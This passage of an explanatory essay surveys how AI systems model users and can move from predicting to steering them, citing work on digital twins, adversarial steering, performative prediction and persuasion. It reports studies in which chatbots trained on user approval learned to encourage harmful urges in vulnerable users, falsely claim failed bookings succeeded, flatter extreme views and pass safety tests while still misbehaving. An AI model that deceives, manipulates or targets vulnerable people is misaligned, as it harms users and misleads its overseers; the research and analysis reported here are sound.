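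Most of these twins ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232. Training language models to be assistants may be part of the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Versions trained as assistants predicted people slightly worse than the original models in almost every comparison, and the gap grew in newer generations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a related effect in conversation. A model's messages scored 1.51 for resemblance to a user's without adjustment, and 3.76 after the researchers shifted its hidden state in a "user" direction. The shift also produced a higher score than telling the model to write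 like a user.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about the participants, such as their age, education and questionnaire results, but this had almost no effect on how well the models predicted individual behavior. The same was true even in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

A record of someone's past behavior can be more useful. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had about 600 people each complete several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behavior in another. When they replaced the person's record with somebody else's, the score in tasks about risk and delay worsened from 0.790 to 0.858. With no record, it was 0.889. The model was therefore using information specific to the person. In tasks about categories and estimates, swapping the record made almost no difference (0.780 against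 0.786), so behavior in one task helps predict some kinds of choice much more than others.

### The tests that operator models faced

Engineers learned the limits of their models of human operators by changing the machine, the target and the operator's experience. Researchers have run some of the same tests on AI systems' models of users.

On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and even one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the scores varied more, from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models they trained beat the best language model that had no training on human choices. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that Centaur itself does better on unfamiliar tasks than the model it was built from, so some of what it learned carries over. On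 tasks left out of its training, Cross-Centaur beat the version of Centaur it was compared with in nine of twelve cases, mostly by small margins.

A digital twin's success on a published experiment may also not carry over to a new one, because the language model may have been trained on text about the published experiment. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a famous study of that effect, but not in a new one. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) avoided this problem by testing its twins on new people and new products, and claims success only for questions about prices.

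When rewards change, a person's past choices predict their next choice less well. In one experiment, Centaur failed to switch options reliably, which is evidence that it predicts people's choices less well in these cases, although the experiment compared it with a simulated learner.

The way a pilot controls an aircraft changes over months of training. Each transcript in Psych-101 covers a single session, so Centaur was fine-tuned on examples of people learning over minutes or hours, but not of the same person before and after long practice.

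Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulated respondents from a survey panel's answers before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. Simulations with personal histories came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values. But the simulations still predicted individuals poorly and did not reproduce how real people's answers to different questions correlate.

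### What each kind of model offers

Learned user models resemble Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor more than Tustin's law, because the predictor also extrapolated from past behavior without a theory of the pilot. It could not separate the pilot's behavior from the plane's, just as a simple count of clicks cannot separate a user's taste from what the user was shown. Unlike the predictor, which started each run with no data, a model trained on many people can make a reasonable first guess about a new user.

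The crossover model has two main parameters, both interpretable. Before anyone flies the aircraft, an engineer who knows the operator's delay can calculate how much more delay the control loop will tolerate. Fine-tuning alone set about 100 million of Centaur's parameters, and nobody can do a comparable calculation with them. Probes recover some of the meaning, one trait at a time.

McRuer and Krendel could also list the conditions under which their description should hold, whereas researchers find the limits of a learned model mainly by testing it. Oh and Gobet do say that their models are trustworthy as a benchmark only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, but a developer still has to judge whether a new situation is one of those kinds.

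Learned models apply to behavior that the engineers could not describe at all. They do not need a random-looking target or a machine that stays the same. They can also use language, in which people often state their goals. An engineer has to supply the operator's goal to the optimal control model, but a chatbot's user may write that they want to stop gambling. Learned models can also use details about one person that the engineers set aside as personal style, although the gains so far are modest.

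Commercial recommenders may still predict well despite the weak results for digital twins. A recommender repeatedly predicts the same kind of choice, often from a long record of the person's past choices, and soon gets feedback, whereas a twin has to answer unfamiliar questions without feedback. The engineers had similarly favorable conditions when they modeled a practiced tracking task. However, a pilot has very few ways to keep an unstable aircraft under control, while a person choosing a video can pick any item on the list. The person's habits narrow that choice, and so does the list itself, which the recommender generates.

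## From predicting a response to steering it

A recommender that can predict which video a person will pick from a list can also change the pick by changing the list. The step from prediction to steering rests on four premises:

1. The system can predict how a person would respond to different inputs that it could give.
2. The system chooses which of these inputs the person gets.
3. It chooses by an objective that depends on the person's response.
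4. The person does not adapt enough to cancel the effect.

If all four hold, the person's response ends up closer to what the objective favors than it would otherwise have been. This can happen without anyone intending it. A company may only have asked its engineers to increase viewing time, and the system then shows each person whatever its model predicts will keep them watching. The person is not necessarily worse off, since the objective could be to get them to exercise more.

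### A worked example

Suppose a manager estimates the chance that a project will finish on time, in percent, by mixing their own view with a system's advice:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) · own view + *w* · advice

If the manager's own view is 50 and the weight *w* is 0.4, advice of 75 yields 0.6 · 50 + 0.4 · 75 = 60. A system whose objective favors an estimate of 60 can work backward to the advice it needs:

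advice = own view + (target − own view) / *w* = 50 + 10 / 0.4 = 75

Whether 75 is an honest forecast does not enter the calculation.

After a few late projects, the manager learns to weight the advice at only 0.2. The same advice now yields 0.8 · 50 + 0.2 · 75 = 55. If the system learns the new weight, it can still reach 60, but only with advice of 100, the top of the scale. At a weight of 0.1, even advice of 100 yields only 55.

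The manager's adaptation therefore makes the system's model wrong and narrows the range of estimates that any advice could produce. New data can fix only the first problem.

### The user as the controlled element

In this example, the manager takes the place of Tustin's gun as the controlled element, and the system takes the gunner's place as the controller. When the manager becomes half as responsive, the system doubles the distance between its advice and the manager's view, much as a practiced operator moves the stick twice as far on a machine with half the gain.

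Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, draws this reversal as an ordinary thermostat loop with the user in place of the house. A sponsor's "influence objective" replaces the set temperature. Cameras, microphones and eye trackers replace the thermometer, and a generative AI system that alters what the user sees and hears replaces the thermostat. The system tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

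In Rosenberg's example, a person sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented reality glasses, which add a simulated couple at the next table chatting about their new car. If the wearer pays more attention when the couple mention the engine, they go on to talk about performance. If the wearer's attention fades when the couple mention the sound system, the couple drop the subject.

This argument is not backed by an experiment, and the comparison with a house overlooks that a person, unlike a house, has a reference signal of their own. Powers's participants held a cursor still against disturbances they could not see, and people should likewise push back, perhaps without noticing, when a system disturbs something they are controlling. Someone with a firm budget for a car is harder to steer on price than on color. Steering should work best where people have no settled goal, cannot perceive the effect,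 or come to adopt a different goal.

The diagram also suggests that the first premise is easier to satisfy than it seems. A simple thermostat has no model of the house and only reacts to the temperature. A system that gets quick feedback can similarly try something, see whether it works, and try something else if it doesn't. Accurate prediction matters more when feedback is slow or a failed attempt has serious consequences.

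### When advice can control a decision

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, worked out how much an algorithm could control a decision by advice alone. They call any human decision maker a "judge." The algorithm recommends a number *n* between 0 and 1, and the judge combines it with *x*′, the features of the case that the judge considers, to reach a decision *y*:

*y* = *g*(*n*, *x*′)

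The algorithm has full control of a case if some recommendation leads to the decision that best meets its objective. This happens exactly when that decision lies within the range the judge would consider. In the project manager example, a weight of 0.1 limits the estimate to between 45 and 55, so no recommendation can produce an estimate of 60.

Xu and Dean illustrate full control with a loan manager who underweights high probabilities, as people commonly do. An applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying has odds of 4 to 1, but this manager acts on the square root of the odds, 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. If the algorithm falsely reports 0.94, or odds of 16 to 1, the manager acts on 4 to 1 and makes the decision that an unbiased manager would have made with a true report.

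More generally, they assume that

odds(*y*) = *δ* · odds(*n*)^*γ*

where *γ* describes how the judge distorts probabilities and *δ* how lenient the judge is toward cases with these features. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient toward women. To get a decision of 0.4 for a woman and a man, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. A judge who follows this equation is always fully controllable, because some recommendation produces any odds the algorithm might need. A judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder, whatever the recommendation, does not follow it.

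The algorithm also has to learn *δ* and *γ*. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line:

ln odds(*y*) = ln *δ* + *γ* · ln odds(*n*)

Two points determine a line, so if the loan manager turns a recommendation of 0.5 into 0.5 and a recommendation of 0.8 into 0.67, then *δ* is 1 and *γ* is one half. The algorithm therefore needs two cases that look the same to the judge but received different recommendations, along with enough variety in the other cases to separate the effects of the features. Honest recommendations can supply such pairs whenever the algorithm uses information that the judge does not. For example, two applicants may look alike to the manager but have different credit scores. A period of honest recommendations can thus provide the data for controlling the judge later.

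Xu and Dean present these results as best-case limits. They assume that the judge decides without random variation and has no private information, and that the algorithm already has the ideal decision for each case.

Evidence from real courts is mixed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Two earlier studies that Xu and Dean cite found that risk scores had little overall effect on judges' detention and sentencing decisions. The findings are compatible if advice mainly changes decisions in close cases. Albright's results also fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much a judge stands to lose from a decision. If so, advice could change decisions without changing anyone's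 beliefs.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

Xu and Dean wrote down an equation for the judge, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, learned a model from data. They trained a small neural network to predict the choices of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. Then they trained a second network, the "adversary," to steer the first. Training the adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than people could have sat through, so they needed a model to train it on. Finally, they tested the adversary by having it run the task for new participants.

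In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and its objective was to get people to choose one of them, the target. The researchers trained the model on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

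In a second task of 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how the person was doing. It put more of the rare symbols toward the end, and people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. The method worked for both a selfish and a fair objective. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first and then much less. Another, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

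These experiments support the first premise, because a model of ordinary behavior remained useful in situations designed to exploit it, though it lost some accuracy. The adversary led the model to choose the target 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people. The gap may partly reflect that the participants came from a different group, but Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push a model into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions are poor. A weakness in a model may also be much smaller in people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that images altered to fool vision models also affect how people classify them, but far less.

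It is less clear how good the model has to be. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm got the model of people to choose the target only 58.1 percent of the time, which suggests that the details matter. But an algorithm with no fitted model, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), got people to choose the target 69.8 percent of the time. Its designers assumed that people like regularity, so the algorithm gave the target's rewards in a regular pattern that broke off whenever the person tried the other side. It was an entry in the competition that the choice task came from, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find out whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological principles do.

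Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that this beat every other entry. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organizers' account, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful approach. The competition had separate tracks for fixed reward schedules and for schedules that respond to a person's choices, so the two accounts may cover different entries. Either way, one correct assumption about people, combined with feedback, worked about as well as a neural network trained on data from hundreds of people.

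Steering reduced the participants' earnings in the competition. With the pattern-based algorithm, people who divided their choices almost evenly earned about 28 rewards, and the others about 24.6. Yet the preference for the target grew during most of the 100 choices. Participants were learning throughout, but from evidence that the algorithm had selected. Those who seldom tried the other side found few of its rewards, so it seemed less rewarding to them.

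### When people adapt

People can adapt better when the influence is easy to see. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car designed to slow down a human driver without a collision. The car used an established method that treats each encounter as a game in which the car moves first and the person chooses the best response. For example, if the car merges into the person's lane, the model predicts that the person will brake.

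Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside this car, and 45 others chose online whether to yield or pass. Each had 36 encounters, divided among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. At first the car slowed people down as predicted. By the end, the online participants passed it more often and the drivers got significantly farther along the road. The drivers had practiced alone until they reached expert scores, so the change was probably not just due to improved driving. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start.

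A *static* model, which assumes that people keep responding in the same way, thus stopped working within a few dozen encounters. Sagheb and colleagues replaced it with one that has three levels:

action = *π*(situation, *z*)

next *z* = *gs*(situation, actions, *z*, *φ*)

next *φ* = *gl*(situation, actions, *φ*)

Here *z* is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and *φ* is the person's rule for changing it, such as "slow down when the car merges." Earlier methods kept *φ* constant. The third equation lets *φ* change after the car has merged too many times.

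In a second experiment, 20 people drove with three versions of the car, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. The version with the static model and a version with random noise added to its movements both lost their influence. The version with the three-level model kept its influence and was still crossing the intersection ahead of people at the end. People rated this version as harder to predict and said they had changed their own driving more.

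A simpler version worked for a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with 11 people walking through a room. Its objective included a bonus for keeping people uncertain about what it was trying to do, so it switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. It had to back up less than a drone that always yielded at the same distance.

The samples were small, and "long-term" here means dozens of encounters rather than years. Still, the results make it less likely that adaptation alone will protect people from steering, because a system can model the adaptation too.

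Xu and Dean reach a different result for a judge who understands what the algorithm is doing. Suppose the true odds for some group of applicants are 1 to 1. The judge wants to double them, while the algorithm's objective is for the decision to match them. If the algorithm reports the true odds, the judge decides on 2 to 1. The algorithm can correct for this by reporting 1 to 2, which the judge doubles to 1 to 1. Once the judge works this out, they double the report to recover the true odds and double it again to get the decision they prefer. The algorithm then has to report 1 to 4, and so on. Eventually it recommends a number near zero for almost everyone, and the recommendation contains almost no information.

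Xu and Dean find that when both sides choose their strategies at the same time, the algorithm can share only coarse information, such as a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the true value. They adapt this result from a 1982 model of "cheap talk" by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides' aims are closer. If the aims are too far apart, the algorithm gives the same recommendation in every case and the judge ignores it.

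The strategic judge avoids being fully controlled but loses much of the information the algorithm could have provided. The project manager who cuts the weight to 0.2 has a similar loss, because the lower weight also discounts honest advice.

The judge does better than the drivers largely because Xu and Dean assume the judge knows the algorithm's objective. The drone worked partly by hiding its objective. Xu and Dean leave open how a judge would detect manipulation in the first place. The fourth premise is therefore most secure where people do not know what a system is trying to achieve and cannot see what it has withheld.

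### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists had met the problem of the static model long before. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the argument now known as the *Lucas critique*, that a model fitted to past data is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because the data reflect how people behaved under the old one. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In some periods unemployment was lower when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and it no longer comes with lower unemployment.

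The manager's weight of 0.4 is a relation of this kind, because it may hold only as long as the advice seems honest. Crowley and Skan raised much the same objection about pilots in 1930, and engineers answered it by finding a rule for how the pilot's response changes with the machine. Economists influenced by Lucas similarly looked for something that stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. That approach is less reliable for a system that may change those preferences too.

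Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of such effects. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain in *Performative Prediction*. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If *D*(*θ*) stands for the data that people produce while model *θ* is in use, the model's *performative risk* is

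PR(*θ*) = average loss of *θ* on data from *D*(*θ*)

Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. Here they change with the model.

A variation on their coin-flip example shows the consequences. Suppose a person picks a certain option with probability

*p* = 0.5 + 0.2 · *q*

where *q* is the system's predicted probability, perhaps because the system displays the option more prominently when *q* is high. A prediction of 0.6 raises the true probability to 0.62. If the developers retrain the model on the new data, it predicts 0.62, which raises the probability to 0.624. The process settles at 0.625, where the prediction and the behavior agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it.

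But 0.625 does not give the smallest error. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², where the first term is the person's own unpredictability. At 0.625 the total is 0.2344. If the system predicts *q* = 0.667, the true probability *p* is only 0.633. The prediction is too high, but the total falls to 0.2333 because the person has become slightly easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the mistake adds. The third premise can therefore hold even when a system's only objective is accuracy. Plain retraining does not optimize for this gain, but a system that accounts for its own influence would.

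Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on people. Otherwise, retraining may never reach one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any learning algorithm with "sublinear regret," which means roughly that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. But a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one, as examples in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) show. Stability also does not show what people would have done without the system. In the example, the stable prediction of 0.625 is correct only because the system made it.

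The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same behavior. The drivers who learned to pass the self-driving car did not behave this way. In this form, performative prediction describes how people respond to a model but not how they learn about it.

### Why an accurate model may require probing

A system that steers people successfully can stop getting the data it needs to keep doing so. If it gives the project manager advice of 75 every time and gets an estimate of 60 every time, the data fit a manager with a view of 50 and a weight of 0.4 on the advice just as well as one with a view of 56.25 and a weight of 0.2.

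Now suppose the estimate drops to 55. The manager may have cut the weight to 0.2, so the system must advise 100 to bring the estimate back to 60. Or the manager may still trust the advice but have grown more pessimistic about the project, with a view of about 42, so advice of 87.5 is enough. The system could distinguish these cases by advising 50 once. The estimate will be 50 if the weight has changed and 45 if the view has. In practice, people's estimates also vary for other reasons, so the system would need several such tests, and small changes in the advice would do little to distinguish the two cases.

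*Probing* means choosing an input for what the response will reveal rather than for its immediate effect. A recommender that shows some items at random is probing. Control engineers call the combination of probing and steering *dual control*.

Probing may harm the people on whom the system tests its inputs. Xu and Dean note that an algorithm could learn how a judge responds by adding noise to its recommendations, but that this might be undesirable because it could make particular decisions less accurate. One of those decisions might be whether a defendant gets bail. They prefer to use the variation already present in honest recommendations. The Lucas critique implies, though, that the judge may respond differently from what those data show once the algorithm starts to exaggerate. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the model on the responses collected during steering and repeating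 the process, which they expect to work in many cases.

A system that plans far enough ahead may begin to probe its users even if its developers never programmed it to. The full method of Sagheb and colleagues plans over many encounters while the person's strategy is still unknown, so an action can be worth taking just because it reveals something useful for later. Simpler methods assume that the strategy will become known at the next step, so probing has no value in them.

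## When influence becomes manipulation

A tutoring program that picks the exercise most likely to correct a pupil's mistake influences the pupil, and few people would object. Influence becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Researchers disagree about how to recognize manipulation, especially in a system that nobody designed to manipulate.

*Influence*, the broadest term, covers any effect on what a person believes, wants or does. *Rational persuasion* gives people reasons and evidence that they can examine. *Nudging* rearranges the options without removing any, as when a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out. *Coercion* leaves only one acceptable option, although the person can still reason clearly about it. *Deception* deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation can also use the truth, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues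 (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. For example, someone who wants to keep you from flying can tell you about real, recent plane crashes.

### Four criteria

Carroll and colleagues find four criteria in existing definitions of manipulation, and problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. To check for one, researchers draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's action, through the person's state, to the reward. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because training may never produce the behavior that the reward favors. A language model can also learn manipulative phrases from its training text without being rewarded for using them.

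Carroll and colleagues attribute *intent* to a system when planning for an effect would explain its behavior, so the term does not have to imply a mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence. This resembles Powers's test for the controlled cursor. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in AI systems.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, a person who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not accept it is being coerced. This division seems to leave out some cases, because a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it and still has other options. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language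 Models for Harmful Manipulation*, include appeals to guilt and fear among the manipulative cues they look for, and such appeals are often open.

The last criterion is *harm*. On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, so anyone applying this definition has to know what would have happened otherwise. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, even if it has no effect or turns out well, because it fails to respect a person's ability to think for themselves.

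### A tutor, a coach and a feed

An AI tutor that chooses the order of math exercises has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it must act on that incentive to be useful. The pupil probably doesn't know why one exercise follows another. A definition based only on incentive, intent and covertness would therefore count the tutor as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. The tutor is acceptable because the pupil benefits, and because the pupil learns by working through the problems. This is true however well the tutor predicts the pupil. But if the tutor used the same user model to predict that false praise would keep the pupil subscribed, and gave the praise for that reason, it would be manipulating the pupil.

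A person who hires a coach to change their eating habits has asked to be influenced, and may not want to hear about every technique in advance. But agreeing to a goal does not mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. If a coaching app invents a health scare, it has deceived the client even if their diet improves.

The feed is harder to judge. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions can gain by making people easier to predict, as the coin-flip example in the previous section showed. Users cannot see this happening, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Whether it harms them depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose that jazz makes up half of what a listener plays, and that a year with a recommender will raise the share to 80 percent. The share would have reached 60 percent without any recommender and 85 percent with a competitor's. The recommender's effect is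 then an increase of 30 points compared with the starting share, an increase of 20 points compared with no recommender, or a decrease of 5 points compared with the competitor's. Whether more jazz is bad for the listener is a separate judgment that someone still has to make.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they would like to change, and afterward whether they approve. This bases the judgment on users' own wishes, although their approval may itself result from the influence.

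### How a reward can favor changing people

Suppose a video feed earns a point for every video a viewer watches. Varied videos earn 5 points per session and leave the viewer's tastes unchanged. A long series earns 4 points in the first session, but the viewer becomes more reluctant to abandon it, so it earns 5 in the second, 6 in the third and 7 in the fourth.

| Sessions counted | Varied videos | Long series |
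|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 |

A system that plans one session ahead will choose varied videos, while one that plans four sessions ahead will choose the series, because four sessions is long enough for it to benefit from the change in the viewer.

Carroll and colleagues note that several platforms seemed to be considering long-term objectives, partly to reduce clickbait, which gets its reward in a single step. Switching to them could replace an obvious kind of manipulation with one that is harder to detect. Short-term objectives do not fully prevent this second kind either. If a company repeatedly adjusts its system and keeps the version that earns the most over a year, the company is selecting for long-term effects even if the system's own objective is short-term.

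It is hard to establish whether commercial feeds do this, since outsiders rarely get access to the models and data. Companies have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower, which is some evidence that their systems had learned to favor these posts, although people also share them without help from an algorithm.

Training chatbots on people's approval creates a similar incentive, because people may rate a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant correct one.

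### The heroin model

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a thought experiment called the *heroin model* to show how an AI system that only tries to satisfy a person's existing preferences could still end up changing them.

The AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If it forces the drug on them, they will desperately seek more. If it leaves them alone, they will make a moderate effort to avoid heroin. At first the AI doesn't know about these reactions. It gives a probability of 0.45 to the person mildly disliking heroin and 0.45 to their strongly disliking it. If forcing the drug on them has a value of −1 in the first case and −2 in the second, the two together contribute

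0.45 · (−1) + 0.45 · (−2) = −1.35

Forcing has a value of at most 2 under any other preference, so the remaining 10 percent can add at most 0.2, and the AI leaves the person alone.

If the AI learns how the person would react in each case, and assumes that people act rationally on preferences that never change, it can only conclude that the person likes heroin a lot if someone has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Under this preference, being forced has a value of 2 and being left alone has a value of 1, so the AI forces heroin on them.

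Once the person craves heroin, the AI predicts them perfectly but treats them much worse. The sensible interpretation is that heroin overwrites what the person wanted, so their craving is no evidence that they wanted the drug beforehand. The AI cannot discover this by observing more behavior, because a sufficiently complicated preference can make any behavior look rational. In the same way, engineers could explain a pilot's unexpected movements by adjusting the cost function.

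One reply is that the same mathematics fits harmless cases. A person given one sock will look for another, and nobody thinks the first sock corrupted their preferences. This supports Armstrong's point, because the AI needs to distinguish the sock case from the heroin case and cannot do so from the person's choices.

The example is extreme because an AI that allowed for human error would not become certain so quickly, and a chatbot has learned from a great deal of writing about addiction. But the AI would still have to decide whether to believe what people say before the drug or after it.

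### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on approval does to chatbots. They used language models to simulate users who gave a chatbot good or bad ratings. In each round, they trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations. The chatbot, a small version of Llama 3, had been through safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case.

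They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or hurting someone, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of going.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure about a risky choice, such as skipping a medicine. Those who took the risk enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
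- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

Most people who seek help would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot also received notes about each user that let it tell the two groups apart. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot helped the user whose notes suggested an independent character with the causes of his anger, but told the one whose notes suggested he was gullible to assert his dominance over his staff and his wife.

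This targeting depends on a user model. A chatbot that could not tell the groups apart would presumably lose more approval from the 98 percent than it gained from the 2 percent, so training would not reinforce the behavior.

Mixing standard safety data into the training data had little effect on the chatbot's harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. These tests also failed to distinguish the chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users from the original.

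The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is harder to catch than a lie about a booking, which the user eventually discovers.

The researchers simulated the vulnerable users and designed them to reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many there are. The evidence about intent is unclear. When the researchers gave the chatbot a private space to reason in, some of its reasoning was consistent with a strategy to manipulate, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded.

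### How much personalization adds

In the largest experiment on real people, giving chatbots information about a person made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The effect should be much larger if chatbots could use that information to find each person's weak point. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

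The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Personalization added 0.43 points, and none of the three methods tested added more than 1 point. These methods gave the models a person's opinion and their reasons for it, and in some cases nine facts about the person, such as age and political party.

One of their techniques resembled the steering described in the previous section. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

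Smaller studies have found mixed results on personalization. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in about two-thirds of trials. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

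The large experiment deserves the most weight, and it is evidence against the fear that a personal profile gives an AI system great power over someone's opinions. It is also consistent with the weak results for digital twins, since a system that cannot predict individuals well has little basis for personalizing.

Two limits remain. First, even a chatbot with no profile of a person adapts to what that person types. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and some of that advantage may come from personalization. Second, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved 2 percent of participants by 20 points and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be 0.4 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but Williams and colleagues found this pattern in simulation.

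### Persuasion by volume

In later experiments, AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

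Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI also raised about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus for charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Changing what people do may not require changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so AI mostly got people to act on a goal they already had.

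A long list of facts can exceed what a person is able to check, even though it looks like rational persuasion. In the 2025 experiment, the most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. In the contest with debaters, how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much was false. The falsehoods may be a byproduct, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Even so, people who cannot tell which claims are true are not really weighing the evidence.

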